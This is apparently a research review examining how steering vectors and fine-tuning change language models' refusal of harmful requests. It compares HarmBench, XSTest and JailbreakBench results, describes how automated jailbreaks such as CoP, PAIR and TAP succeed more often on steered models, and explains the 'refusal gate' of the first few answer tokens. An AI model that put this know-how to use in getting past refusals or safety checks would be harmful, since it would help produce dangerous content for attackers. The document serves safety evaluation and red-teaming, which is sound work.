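*Group-Balanced Supervised Fine-Tuning for Knowledge-Intensive Domains* (2026) describes a refusal test after fine-tuning that does include such a check, with 420 harmful prompts, 350 harmless ones and five training runs. The repeated runs are important because over-refusal can vary between runs of the same training recipe. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), two such runs on Qwen3-8B differed by up to 8 points in over-refusal on XSTest, but by at most 2.3 points in the rate of harmful answers.

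### Sycophancy steering and the conflicting benchmarks

On Llama, sycophancy steering raised HarmBench attack success from 8.2% to 11.9%, but compliance with unsafe XSTest prompts fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. On the smaller Qwen, HarmBench attack success fell from 20% to 14% and StrongREJECT from 17% to 5%, but XSTest compliance rose slightly. On the larger Qwen, HarmBench attack success did not change, StrongREJECT fell from 67% to 61%, and XSTest compliance rose from 42% to 59%.

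A developer who ran only HarmBench would conclude that steering made Llama slightly less safe and did not affect the larger Qwen's safety. One who ran only XSTest would conclude that it made Llama slightly safer and the larger Qwen much less safe.

Different prompts alone can cause a conflict like this. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K math problems and compared it with the original on four sets of harmful prompts, using the same automated judge for all four. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers much less often than the original on one set and more often on another.

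Judges can also disagree about the same answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, collected 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave under one type of attack and scored them with eight automated judges. The attack success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A human annotator counted 48 of the answers as successful attacks, and the HarmBench classifier missed 21 of them. Most of those it missed on the newer model were responses to requests for misinformation, such as fake news.

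Part of the disagreement arises because some judges assess whether the model did what the user asked, while others assess whether the answer could cause harm. If sycophancy steering made the larger Qwen more likely to answer dangerous requests but made its answers vaguer, its XSTest compliance would rise, but its StrongREJECT score, which also depends on how detailed an answer is, could fall.

This would fit the numbers, but Tang and colleagues used a different judge with each set of prompts, so their results can't separate the effect of the judge from that of the prompts. Running all three judges on the same answers would help separate the two.

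### Did steering add safety or limit damage?

Even without steering, attack success on HarmBench varied widely with the training data. After training on sycophancy data, it was 8% on Llama, 20% on the smaller Qwen and 48% on the larger one. After training on hallucination data, it was 61%, 72% and 91%, in the same order. The original models were the same in both cases, so the data (or the way the models learnt from it) must account for most of the gap.

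Tang and colleagues infer that the hallucination data eroded refusal, and that much of steering's effect was to counteract this. One possible explanation is that training a model to answer confidently when it doesn't know the answer also teaches it to answer more questions in general, including ones it should refuse. If the hallucination vector contains some of this general readiness to answer, adding the vector during training would reduce how much the weights change to produce that readiness, so more of the model's original tendency to refuse would survive.

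On this account, preventative steering protects refusal from the damage a particular dataset would do, so it might not help a developer whose data does no such damage.

Tang and colleagues do not report attack success rates for the three models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell how much damage there was. Other work can't supply this baseline, because the effect of fine-tuning varies so much. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained two small models on each of two harmless instruction datasets, and all four resulting models fulfilled substantially more unsafe requests. When they instead trained one of the models on its own answers to the same questions, it lost much less of its safety, which suggests that the content of the data causes most of the loss. But Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that training a 4-billion-parameter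 Qwen3 model on math problems reduced its rate of harmful answers from 27.0% to 8.5%.

The unsteered sycophancy-trained models offer a rough comparison. On Llama, hallucination steering lowered attack success to 22.0%, still well above the sycophancy model's 8.2%. Steering therefore removed much, but not all, of the extra vulnerability associated with the hallucination data. On the two Qwen models, attack success fell to 4.4% and 6.3%, far below the 20% and 48% for their sycophancy versions. Steering may have added some safety of its own, or the gap may only reflect damage to refusal from the sycophancy data.

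Any vector might also have protected refusal by interfering with what the model learnt. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) ran controls for a related method. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to show an unwanted trait. They attach it during fine-tuning and remove it afterwards, much as preventative steering does with a vector. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size had almost no effect on what the model learnt. An adapter trained on a different trait reduced the unwanted trait in several experiments, but significantly less than the adapter trained on the unwanted trait itself.

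So random interference probably isn't enough to explain the effect, at least for adapters, but the effect may not be entirely specific to the trait either. Riché and colleagues measured traits, and the same controls would be worth running with steering vectors and harmful requests.

A more direct test would use fine-tuning data that doesn't weaken refusal. Chen and Arditi have already steered against hallucination while fine-tuning a model on ordinary medical conversations. If someone repeated this and attack success fell below the original model's, the vector would be adding safety. If attack success stayed the same, the better explanation would be that the vector only limits damage from fine-tuning.

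### How much could be chance?

Tang and colleagues trained each version once and give no confidence intervals. They also don't give the number of HarmBench requests, but every rate they report to one decimal place matches a whole number out of 159. If there were 159 requests, the rise on Llama under sycophancy steering, from 8.2% to 11.9%, is from 13 harmful answers to 19. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent samples, the 95% confidence interval for the change is about −3 to +10 percentage points.

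That interval doesn't account for randomness in training. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed (the number that fixes the random choices made during training). At one stage of training, the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82%. Scores can vary even without retraining. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) reports variation of up to 4.8 points from repeating the same attack evaluation with different seeds.

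The Llama rise is too small to count as evidence that sycophancy steering weakens refusal, and the six-point fall in HarmBench attack success on the smaller Qwen is no better evidence that steering strengthens it. The 17-point rise in XSTest compliance on the larger Qwen is more worrying. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts, so if Tang and colleagues used all of them, the model complied with about 34 more than before. That difference is larger than Fraser and colleagues saw between seeds, though they tested different models and prompts. It is the audit's best evidence that preventative steering can do harm, but it comes from one pair of training runs on the model whose layers were chosen by an educated guess.

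Chance can't explain the fall in attack success under hallucination steering. The drops were 39, 68 and 85 points on the three models, and on each model attack success fell over a series of separately trained versions. The exact shape of the curve is less certain. On Llama, attack success was lowest, at 14.5%, with a coefficient of 2.25, and rose to 22.0% at 3. Stronger steering might start to undo the benefit, but different seeds could also produce a difference of 12 harmful answers out of 159.

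The results also cover a narrow range of attacks. Tang and colleagues did not use adaptive attacks, and a model that refuses nearly all of HarmBench could still comply with a persistent attacker.

### No comparison with inference-time steering

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the same vectors at inference time, but measured only trait scores and coherence. The audit therefore can't show which method is better for safety.

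The trait scores also can't be compared fairly, because inference-time steering was tested on a much easier task. The audit applied it to the original models, where the trait scores were only 4–34% to begin with, and it pushed every score below 6%. Preventative steering had to work against fine-tuning data that drove the scores to between 89% and 100%. The audit used the original models for inference-time steering because the vectors came from their activations, and to isolate the vectors' effect from that of fine-tuning.

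Under inference-time steering, coherence stayed above 89% in five of the six cases, but steering Llama against hallucination at a coefficient of 3 reduced it to 40%. If the audit had measured attack success on that steered model, a low rate might have meant only that its answers made no sense.

A fair comparison would apply inference-time steering to the fine-tuned models, as Chen and Arditi did for fact learning, and choose coefficients that give both methods the same trait score. It would then measure how often each model gives harmful answers.

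### Why the trait survived

In the fact-learning experiment, a coefficient of 1.25 brought hallucination on the smaller Qwen back to its original level. In the audit, the same model still scored 77.3% for hallucination at a coefficient of 3. The most likely reason for the difference is that Chen and Arditi steered every layer, while Tang and colleagues steered one.

A steering vector at a single layer may not fully reproduce the trait during training. Heyman and Vandeputte found that prompting a model to be sycophantic changed its activations strongly at some tokens and barely at others, whereas an ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every token. They also point out that steering one layer can fully reproduce a prompt's effect only if the prompt has no further effect in later layers. If a single vector reproduces the trait poorly, the steered model still doesn't fully match its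 training examples, and the optimiser changes the weights to make up the difference.

A model can also learn to bypass an intervention at one layer during training. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) tried to stop a model from becoming broadly misaligned by blocking certain internal features at layer 20 during fine-tuning. With longer training the misalignment came back, even when the researchers froze all the layers above that one. This is only an analogy for preventative steering, which adds a vector instead of suppressing features, but it suggests that a model can learn the same behaviour by another route.

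The data probably matters too. Chen and Arditi trained their model on true facts, which it could learn without hallucinating more. The audit's data raised hallucination scores almost to the top of the scale, so most of the examples presumably showed the trait, and a model could hardly learn to imitate them without acquiring the trait. But Chen and Arditi say that preventative steering also worked in their earlier experiments with data that induced bad traits, so the data may not be the whole explanation.

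Riché and colleagues provide some independent evidence that partial suppression is common. In nine experiments, they compared preventative steering at a coefficient of 5 with their adapters and several other methods. Preventative steering was one of the better existing methods, but two of the three kinds of adapter suppressed unwanted traits more strongly on average, though the confidence intervals on the averages were wide. In an experiment on sycophancy in a model without instruction training, only the adapters suppressed the trait. Methods that suppressed the unwanted trait more tended to preserve less of what the model was supposed to learn.

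Repeating the audit on the same data with every layer steered would show how much the number of layers matters. It could also change the safety results. The hallucination vector reduced attack success by up to 85 points while leaving most of the trait in place, and these experiments don't show what would happen to refusal at a strength that removed the trait entirely.

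## Reducing over-refusal and its effect on jailbreak resistance

In Tang and colleagues' audit, steering against hallucination unintentionally made models refuse harmful requests more often. Developers also deliberately steer models to refuse less, so that they stop rejecting harmless requests that only look dangerous. Goyal and Daumé tested whether this also weakens refusals of harmful requests. The steered models still refused nearly all plainly harmful requests, but jailbreaks worked on them much more often.

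### How they trained the vectors

The experiments tested five steering methods on four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Three of the methods use types of vector already described: a difference of means, the weights of a classifier (a linear probe), and a vector optimised directly to make the desired answers likely (a supervised vector). ReFT-r1 trains one vector to serve as both the classifier and the supervised vector. Partial orthogonalisation takes a direction for over-refusal, subtracts the part it shares with genuine refusal, and removes the remainder from the model's activations.

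Goyal and Daumé used 256 examples to train the vectors and 100 more to choose the settings. The positive examples paired harmless requests, including some that look harmful, with helpful answers, while the negative examples paired only the harmful-looking ones with refusals. A vector trained on these examples should point from refusing harmless requests that look harmful towards answering them.

Those examples do not train the vector to preserve genuine refusals. Goyal and Daumé therefore trained a second version of every method except partial orthogonalisation, which protects refusal by design. For this version, they added harmful requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), paired with refusals, to the positive examples. They did not add harmful answers as negative examples, because training on those might have taught the models something dangerous.

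### Difference of means on Llama-3.1-8B

The simplest method on the largest model gives a typical result. The steering vector is the version trained with refusal examples, applied with a coefficient of 1. The look-alike requests come from PHTest (also used in training) and the hard part of OR-Bench (not used in training).

| Measure | Unsteered | Steered | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with look-alike requests, PHTest | 84% | 92% | +8 |
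| Compliance with look-alike requests, OR-Bench | 43% | 58% | +15 |
| MMLU | 55% | 48% | −7 |
| GSM8K | 45% | 50% | +5 |
| Safety on direct harmful requests | 0.97 | 0.93 | −4 |
| Safety on the same kind of request with a jailbreak text | 0.55 | 0.27 | −28 |

The safety score is one minus the harmfulness score from Llama Guard 2. A safety score of 0.27 means Llama Guard 2 classified roughly 73% of the answers as harmful, up from 45% before steering.

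A developer who checked every row except the last would probably be satisfied. The model answers more harmless requests, including kinds that the vector's training examples did not cover. Goyal and Daumé report that neither the fall in MMLU score nor the fall in safety on direct requests is statistically significant. JailbreakBench has only 100 harmful requests, so a four-point fall is about four requests.

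Partial orthogonalisation is an example of this. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible* and tested it on five chat models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Compliance with the hard OR-Bench requests rose by 13 to 51 points, while compliance with plain harmful requests never rose by more than four. MMLU scores changed by less than a point. They reasonably concluded that the method preserved safety, but they did not test it with jailbreak texts. When Goyal and Daumé tested it on Llama-3.1-8B, safety fell by 25 points on jailbreak texts and by three on direct requests.

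### The range across models

The next table gives the range over all five methods for each model, using the vectors trained with refusal examples.

| Model | Change in PHTest compliance | Change in safety, direct requests | Unsteered safety under jailbreaks | Loss under jailbreaks, in points | The same loss, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +4 to +10 | −10 to +1 | 0.55 | 19–30 | 35–55% |
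| Qwen2.5-7B | +4 to +10 | −3 to +5 | 0.60 | 5–18 | 8–30% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +16 to +32 | −8 to +1 | 0.92 | 8–15 | 9–16% |
| Gemma-2-2B | +9 to +18 | +4 | 0.60 | 10–16 | 17–27% |

Safety under jailbreaks fell in all 20 combinations of model and method. In nine of them, including every method on Gemma, safety on direct requests rose. A developer who tested only direct requests would have thought that steering had made the model safer in those cases.

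Some of the safety loss also appeared on direct requests. Llama-3.1-8B lost ten points there with the linear probe, and Llama-3.2-3B lost seven or eight with three of the methods. With the linear probe, Llama-3.2-3B lost eight points on both direct requests and jailbreaks, so the jailbreaks revealed no additional loss.

The 35–55% drop in jailbreak robustness that Goyal and Daumé report for Llama-3.1-8B is a relative loss, the 19–30 points in the table divided by the starting score of 0.55. (Their text gives 20–30% for Qwen, which leaves out the supervised vector's much smaller loss.)

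Relative losses can make models look more different than they are. Difference-of-means steering lowered jailbreak resistance by 16 points on Gemma and 15 on Llama-3.2-3B, but the relative losses are 27% and 16% because the Llama model started from a much higher score. The Llama model looks worse when the comparison uses the relative increase in harmful answers. Its rate nearly tripled, from about 8% to 23%, while Gemma's rose from about 40% to 56%.

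Goyal and Daumé also report that the methods that most reduced over-refusal were often the ones that most weakened jailbreak resistance. On Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe had both the largest gain on PHTest and the largest loss under jailbreaks. The pattern is loose, though. On Qwen, three methods with the same ten-point gain on PHTest lost between 14 and 18 points under jailbreaks. Llama-3.2-3B had by far the largest gains of the four models but lost less than Llama-3.1-8B with every method. The loss seems to depend at least as much on the model as on how far steering reduces over-refusal.

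### What the refusal examples achieved

Adding harmful requests with refusals to the training data did very little to prevent the loss under jailbreaks. Difference-of-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B lost 28 points with or without these examples. Averaged over the four models, the difference of means, the linear probe and ReFT-r1 lost about 17 points either way.

A likely reason is that most of these vectors are constants. Refusal examples can change the direction of a difference-of-means vector, but the developer still adds the same vector to every request, harmful or not. The examples also contained only undisguised requests, so even a more flexible method would have had no examples of refusing disguised ones.

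With the supervised vector, by contrast, adding refusal examples cut the average loss under jailbreaks from about 22 points to 12, but the vector no longer reduced over-refusal on some models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the version with refusal examples lowered compliance with the OR-Bench requests by 21 points, while the version without them raised it by 32.

On Qwen, the supervised vector also caused the only significant loss of general abilities in the over-refusal experiments. MMLU accuracy fell from 62% to 33%, where guessing would score 25%. GSM8K accuracy fell from 19% to 2%, and perplexity rose from about 4 to 16, which suggests much less fluent text. Without the refusal examples, the same method lowered Qwen's MMLU accuracy by only three points.

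The optimiser had to find a single vector to add that would make helpful answers more likely after some requests and refusals more likely after others, and one vector may not be able to do both. On Qwen, the optimiser seems to have found one that disrupts the model generally. Some of Qwen's answers under jailbreaks may therefore have been harmless only because they were incoherent, which makes its five-point loss, the smallest in the study, less impressive.

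### Why disguised requests get through

Goyal and Daumé explain the loss with their activation plots, in which disguised harmful requests lie close to harmless ones. They trained the steering vectors to increase compliance along the directions that separate harmless requests from harmful ones. The same steering can then make the model answer a disguised harmful request while it still refuses an undisguised one, as in the refusal-margin example.

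They conclude from this that any method relying solely on these directions may inherently struggle to preserve jailbreak resistance. That would follow if the model really represented a disguised request as harmless, but the plots don't establish that it does.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's request with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the fixed markers that a chat model's template adds after the request. For cases where a model had mistakenly answered a harmful request or refused a harmless one, they checked whether the activations at each position were closer to those for harmful requests the model refused or harmless requests it answered.

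When the model answered a harmful request, its internal representation resembled those of other harmful requests at the last token of the user's request, but those of harmless requests at the last token of the whole prompt. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. The representation at the end of the request therefore seems to reflect mainly whether the request is harmful, and the one at the end of the prompt whether the model is about to refuse.

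Goyal and Daumé took their activations from the last token position. Unsteered Qwen already gave harmful answers to about 40% of the requests with jailbreak texts, so the activations for many of these requests may lie near those for harmless requests just because the model was going to answer both. Zhao and colleagues make this point about similar earlier plots.

They also tested the difference by steering. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, and the correct answer for a harmless request was "No". Adding a harmfulness direction, taken from the end of the request, made the model say that harmless requests could cause harm. Adding the refusal direction generally did not, even though either direction could make the model refuse harmless requests when the question was left out.

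Some jailbreaks in their experiments weakened the refusal signal while the model's activations still represented the request as harmful. Others, which rephrased the request persuasively, sometimes changed both the refusal signal and the representation of harmfulness. Their models were older than Goyal and Daumé's, but *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions also diverge in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B, with a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B.

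On either account, steering towards compliance would make jailbreaks more effective, because the model is already closer to answering a disguised request. This could be avoided if the model still represents the harm somewhere else, since a steering method could use that representation, but not if the model no longer represents the harm at all. A useful first step would be to redraw the plots with only the disguised requests that the unsteered model refused, since those are the only ones that steering can change from refused to answered.

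### Steering a model to follow a supplied document

The same problem appeared in the second half of the study, which did not involve refusal. When a supplied document contradicts what a model learnt in training, the model often ignores it and answers from memory. Goyal and Daumé used the same five methods to steer the same four models to follow the document.

One of their questions is who won the NCAA basketball championship in 1994. The true answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks. In the altered document, the winner is Duke, and a model that follows the document should answer Duke. It should still answer Arkansas when it is given no document or a distractor, in this case a sentence about Kentucky winning in 1996.

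Difference-of-means steering on Llama-3.1-8B raised accuracy on the altered documents from 35% to 52%. Accuracy with no document barely changed, from 49% to 48%, but accuracy with a distractor (an irrelevant document) fell from 46% to 25%. The distractor therefore lowered accuracy by 23 points after steering, compared with three points before.

| Model | Gain on altered documents, in points | Change with no document | Unsteered accuracy with a distractor | Loss with a distractor, in points |
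|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–22 | −6 to +3 | 46% | 21–25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21–27 | −3 to +5 | 25% | 17–24 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8–15 | −7 to 0 | 22% | 14–18 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8–14 | −4 to +2 | 14% | 10–13 |

The weaker models lost fewer points mainly because they started with lower accuracy. ReFT-r1 left Qwen with 1% accuracy on questions with a distractor, and difference-of-means steering left Gemma with 1%.

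The training examples suggest why. Whenever an example included a document, the correct response was to take the answer from it. The examples meant to preserve the model's own knowledge had no document. A vector that makes the model use any document it is given would therefore fit every example and fail only when the document is irrelevant. The over-refusal data had a similar gap, since it included harmful requests but no disguised ones.

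*Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes between steering that makes a model rely more on its context in general and steering that changes how it weighs separate pieces of evidence. General reliance suits tasks where every passage matters, such as reasoning about a series of dated events. Goyal and Daumé's vectors seem to have produced something close to general reliance, which is the wrong behaviour when a search tool returns an irrelevant page.

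They counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched the original answer, so their scores don't distinguish a steered model that said "Kentucky" from one that said the document didn't answer the question. The second response is a much less serious error, and arguably what a model told to rely on its document should do. Counting how often the models gave the distractor's answer would separate the two.

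Steering mostly preserved general abilities, though the supervised vector was again the main exception. On Llama-3.1-8B, it cut MMLU accuracy from 55% to 28%, barely above guessing. The steered model still answered 52% of the NQ questions correctly without a document, slightly more than before steering. It can't have lost most of its factual knowledge, so the vector probably damaged its ability to handle the multiple-choice format or to reason through the options. GSM8K accuracy also fell by 17 points, which makes some loss of reasoning plausible.

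### How far the results can be trusted

The largest model Goyal and Daumé tested had 8 billion parameters, a limit they attribute to their computing budget. Wang and colleagues' results on a 70-billion-parameter model show that a larger model can also pass the direct test after steering, but they don't show how it would respond to jailbreaks. Larger models with more safety training might be more resistant to jailbreaks before steering and lose less of that resistance. Llama-3.2-3B gives some support for this because it was the most resistant of the four models before steering, although its harmful answers still multiplied afterward.

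All the jailbreak results come from the same 25 texts, taken from a collection circulated online. The 2,500 test prompts built from them are therefore far from independent, and a different 25 texts could give a noticeably larger or smaller loss of jailbreak resistance. The texts are also fixed, and adaptive attacks might do better against both the steered and the unsteered model, which could widen or narrow the gap between them.

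JailbreakBench supplied harmful requests for both training and testing, and with only 100 available, some overlap is possible. Any overlap would have made the direct-request scores look better for the vectors trained with refusal examples. Overlap can't explain the main result, because the vectors trained without those examples show the same pattern.

The automated judge is a more serious concern. *JailbreakBench* found that Llama Guard 2 agreed with the majority of three human experts on 87.7% of 300 cases, with similar false positive and false negative rates. If such errors affect steered and unsteered answers equally, they tend to shrink a measured difference between the two rather than create one.

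If the automated judge makes different errors on steered and unsteered answers, those errors could create an apparent loss of jailbreak resistance. *SoK* (2026) found that automated judges often go wrong by relying on surface cues, such as an answer that opens with "sure", or by misjudging harmful content in a fictional setting. Steering for compliance probably makes such openings more common, and jailbreak texts often set up a fiction. If the judge counted some compliant-sounding but harmless answers as harmful, the measurements would overstate the loss. Goyal and Daumé published only aggregate scores and withheld the answers to avoid spreading harmful material, so other researchers would have to rerun the experiment to check this.

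Only a great many such errors could produce a 28-point loss, and a quirk of the judge could not explain the fall in accuracy with distractors, which was scored by exact matching. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly certain on small models. Human readers would need to assess its size and how dangerous the extra answers were.

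## Steering for compliance or JSON output

Goyal and Daumé tested their steered models with prewritten jailbreak texts. An attacker can also read the model's answers and try again. Xiong and colleagues tested this kind of attack on models steered for two everyday purposes, complying with harmless requests and answering in JSON. Both kinds of steering made the models answer harmful requests more often, although both vectors came from harmless data.

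### Who controls the steering

Much of the earlier work on steering and safety assumed that an attacker steers the model to make it less safe. In Xiong and colleagues' setup, the developer builds the vector and applies the same one to every request. The attacker can't see or change the vector or read the model's activations, and can only send prompts and read the answers, like any online user. The attacker doesn't need to know that the developer is steering the model.

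The main experiments used Llama-2-7B-Chat, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B-it, all from 2023 or 2024. Xiong and colleagues measured the benefit of each kind of steering on 100 harmless prompts and the harm on the 400 requests in HarmBench. They first sent the HarmBench requests exactly as written.

| Model | Steering | Intended benefit | Attack success on direct requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Compliance | Refusals of harmless prompts: 9% to 6% | 0% to 16% |
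| Llama-2-7B | JSON | Valid JSON: 61% to 74% | 0% to 11.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Compliance | Refusals of harmless prompts: 2% to 0% | 2% to 38.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | JSON | Valid JSON: 63% to 69% | 2% to 20% |
| Gemma-7B | Compliance | Refusals of harmless prompts: 18% to 1% | 3.25% to 25.5% |
| Gemma-7B | JSON | Valid JSON: 69% to 81% | 3.25% to 15.5% |

Compliance steering seems to do far more harm than good on Llama-3-8B. The model refused two fewer harmless prompts out of 100, but its harmful answers rose from 8 to 154 out of 400. Gemma also became less safe, but the benefit was larger, since steering removed 17 needless refusals in every 100. The steered models also gave somewhat better answers to ordinary questions, though their win rates against GPT-4 stayed below 5%.

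Direct requests plainly reveal the damage from steering for compliance or JSON output, so the developer would have noticed it with even a basic safety test. In Goyal and Daumé's experiments, direct requests mostly failed to reveal the damage.

### Was the compliance steering too strong?

Xiong and colleagues chose the coefficient for compliance steering, about 1.3, by trying several values on Llama-3-8B, and then used it on the other models. They wanted good answers to ordinary questions and a low refusal rate, but they measured refusals on 100 harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench. A developer who only wanted fewer needless refusals would have no reason to look for a coefficient that makes the model refuse fewer harmful requests.

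The steering may therefore be stronger than the benign purpose required, especially on Llama-3-8B, which rarely refused the harmless prompts even before steering. A fairer test would measure attack success at the weakest coefficient that gives most of the benefit.

The refusal rates for Llama-3-8B are also doubtful, because the two automated judges that Xiong and colleagues used on the harmful SorryBench requests disagreed widely. Compliance steering reduced the model's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to a small classifier trained to recognise refusals, but from 86% to 30% according to a fine-tuned Mistral model. The judges' rates were much closer for the other two models before steering (85% and 90% on both models), so the small classifier probably misses many refusals worded in Llama 3's style.

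That classifier also produced the refusal rates for harmless prompts in the table. If it missed refusals there too, the unsteered Llama-3-8B refused more than 2% of harmless prompts, and steering may have helped more than the table shows. The rise in harmful answers was measured with a separate HarmBench judge, so it doesn't depend on this classifier.

JSON steering avoids the problem with the coefficient because a formula sets its strength. Xiong and colleagues chose the layer that produced the most valid JSON, without regard to refusal. JSON steering did less harm than compliance steering on every model, but its harm is better evidence of an unintended effect because JSON steering was not meant to change what the model refuses.

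Still, it isn't clear how much of this harm comes from steering itself. A model that has to answer in JSON must open with a bracket or a brace, which makes an apologetic refusal less likely. Asking for JSON in the prompt might have a similar effect. Xiong and colleagues do not report attack success for an unsteered model prompted to answer in JSON, which would be the natural comparison because most developers would use a prompt instead of steering.

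JSON steering also had little effect on the harmful SorryBench requests, where refusal rates scored by the Mistral judge fell by three to five points. On Llama-3-8B, the refusal rate fell three points on SorryBench, while attack success rose 18 points on HarmBench. These results don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks contain different requests and their judges use different criteria, but they leave the size of the effect uncertain.

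### Automated attacks on steered models

Xiong and colleagues then ran three automated attacks, CoP, PAIR and TAP, against the steered models. They ran CoP on all 400 HarmBench requests with the three main models, and ran smaller tests with 50 requests each. The smaller tests also included Llama-3-8B-RR, a version of Llama 3 with extra training against harmful output, and GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI with about 20 billion parameters. They tested these two models only with compliance steering because the JSON steering software did not support them.

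| Model and attack | Requests | No steering | JSON steering | Compliance steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, CoP | 400 | 77% | 88.75% | 94.25% |
| Llama-3-8B, CoP | 400 | 71% | 79.5% | 81.25% |
| Gemma-7B, CoP | 400 | 71% | 90.25% | 93.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, PAIR | 50 | 10% | 14% | 20% |
| Llama-2-7B, TAP | 50 | 20% | 26% | 34% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR, direct requests | 50 | 0% | – | 2% |
| Llama-3-8B-RR, CoP | 50 | 52% | – | 70% |
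| GPT-OSS-20B, direct requests | 50 | 0% | – | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, CoP | 50 | 62% | – | 84% |

(The text of *Steering Externalities* rounds 94.25% up to 95%. It also mentions rates of up to 99%, but no rate in its tables is higher than 94.25%. For Gemma with JSON steering, it prints a rise of 9.25 points where the two rates differ by 19.25.)

The CoP attack succeeded on most requests even without steering. It failed on 23% of requests to Llama-2-7B, and compliance steering cut that to less than 6%, a drop of about three quarters. On Gemma, the failure rate fell from 29% to 6.5%. Steering weakened Llama-3-8B the least against CoP, though it had weakened that model the most against direct requests.

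The 400-request tests don't clearly support Xiong and colleagues' description of steering as a "force multiplier" for jailbreaks. Compliance steering raised attack success on Llama-2-7B by 16 points with direct requests and 17 points under CoP. On Gemma, it added about 22 points in both conditions. On Llama-3-8B, it added 36.5 points with direct requests but only 10 under CoP, where unsteered success was already above 70% and left little room for a larger rise.

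The two extra models fit the description better. Steering raised the rate of harmful answers on GPT-OSS-20B by 6 points with direct requests and 22 under CoP, and on Llama-3-8B-RR by 2 and 18. A developer who tested only direct requests would have seen three extra harmful answers out of 50 on the first model and one on the second. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* reports the same pattern for various other vectors, with shifts usually under 15 points on plain requests and often above 30 under simple jailbreak templates.

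With only 50 requests, most of the changes in the smaller tests could individually be due to chance. Under PAIR, for example, successes rose from 5 to 10 with compliance steering. Only the 22-percentage-point rise on GPT-OSS-20B is clearly larger than sampling error would explain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 39 points if the two sets of answers are independent. But all eight comparisons go in the same direction, which would be unlikely if steering had no effect.

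The automated attacks also add randomness. When Xiong and colleagues tested a safety-aware vector called STEER-BIND on Llama-3-8B, they also reported new figures for ordinary compliance steering. CoP succeeded on 93% of requests with that steering, up from 81.25% in the earlier test, while the unsteered rate was almost the same (73%, compared with 71%). The estimated effect of steering was therefore 10 points in the earlier test and 20 in the later one. Xiong and colleagues don't explain the difference, which is a reason not to read much into the ranking of the models.

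### Other vectors and the conference version

The figures so far come from a February 2026 preprint. Xiong and colleagues later presented the work at ICML 2026, and their conference abstract adds steering for truthfulness and for better reasoning to the benign purposes that weakened safety, but doesn't give separate results for them. The abstract keeps the headline claim of attack success above 80%, but softens the preprint's conclusion that benign steering "systematically erodes" the safety margin to "can erode".

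The softer wording suits the evidence better because the evidence covers only five models and a non-random sample of the vectors a developer might want. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also argues that much of the harm comes from a part of the vector that developers can remove.

In *OPIUM*, another group (Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with different vectors. They steered Qwen2.5-7B towards corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or shutdown by the people in charge, which developers would normally count as a safety property. The steered model became more corrigible on a multiple-choice test, but attack success on 320 direct HarmBench requests rose from 28.7% to 45.0%, or about 52 more harmful answers. The unsteered model scored 32.5% on the same number of requests elsewhere in the paper, so the baseline varies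 by a few points between tests, but that variation is too small to explain the whole rise.

A model's willingness to be corrected by an operator may overlap with its willingness to do what a user asks, which could explain the corrigibility result. The connection between JSON output and bomb-making is harder to see. Xiong and colleagues' explanation is meant to cover both results.

### Refusal in the first few tokens

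Their explanation begins with an idea from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024). That paper found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a model's answer to a harmful request, so that the model opens with something like "I can't help with that". This is called shallow safety alignment. In one of the paper's experiments, making simple refusal openings more likely in a model without safety training was enough to make it about as safe as a safety-trained model.

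The opening also shapes what follows. After an apology, the most natural continuation is a refusal, and after "Sure, here is", it is an answer. Xiong and colleagues express this by splitting the probability of a whole response in two:

P(response | request) = P(opening | request) × P(rest | request, opening)

They call the first factor the refusal gate and the second autoregressive inertia. On their account, steering mainly acts on the first.

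A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an unsteered model opens without a refusal on 2% of harmful requests, then gives a harmful answer in 90% of those cases, and never gives one after opening with a refusal. Its attack success rate is 0.02 × 0.9, or 1.8%. If steering raises the share of non-refusing openings to 40% without changing how the model continues from any given opening, the attack success rate becomes 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, which is twenty times the original rate.

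This account explains how JSON steering can weaken refusal even though the vector is unrelated to harm. A vector that makes an opening brace more likely must make other openings less likely, and without steering, the most likely opening to a harmful request was a refusal. If the account is right, any vector that makes particular opening words more likely, including emotional ones, could also weaken refusal.

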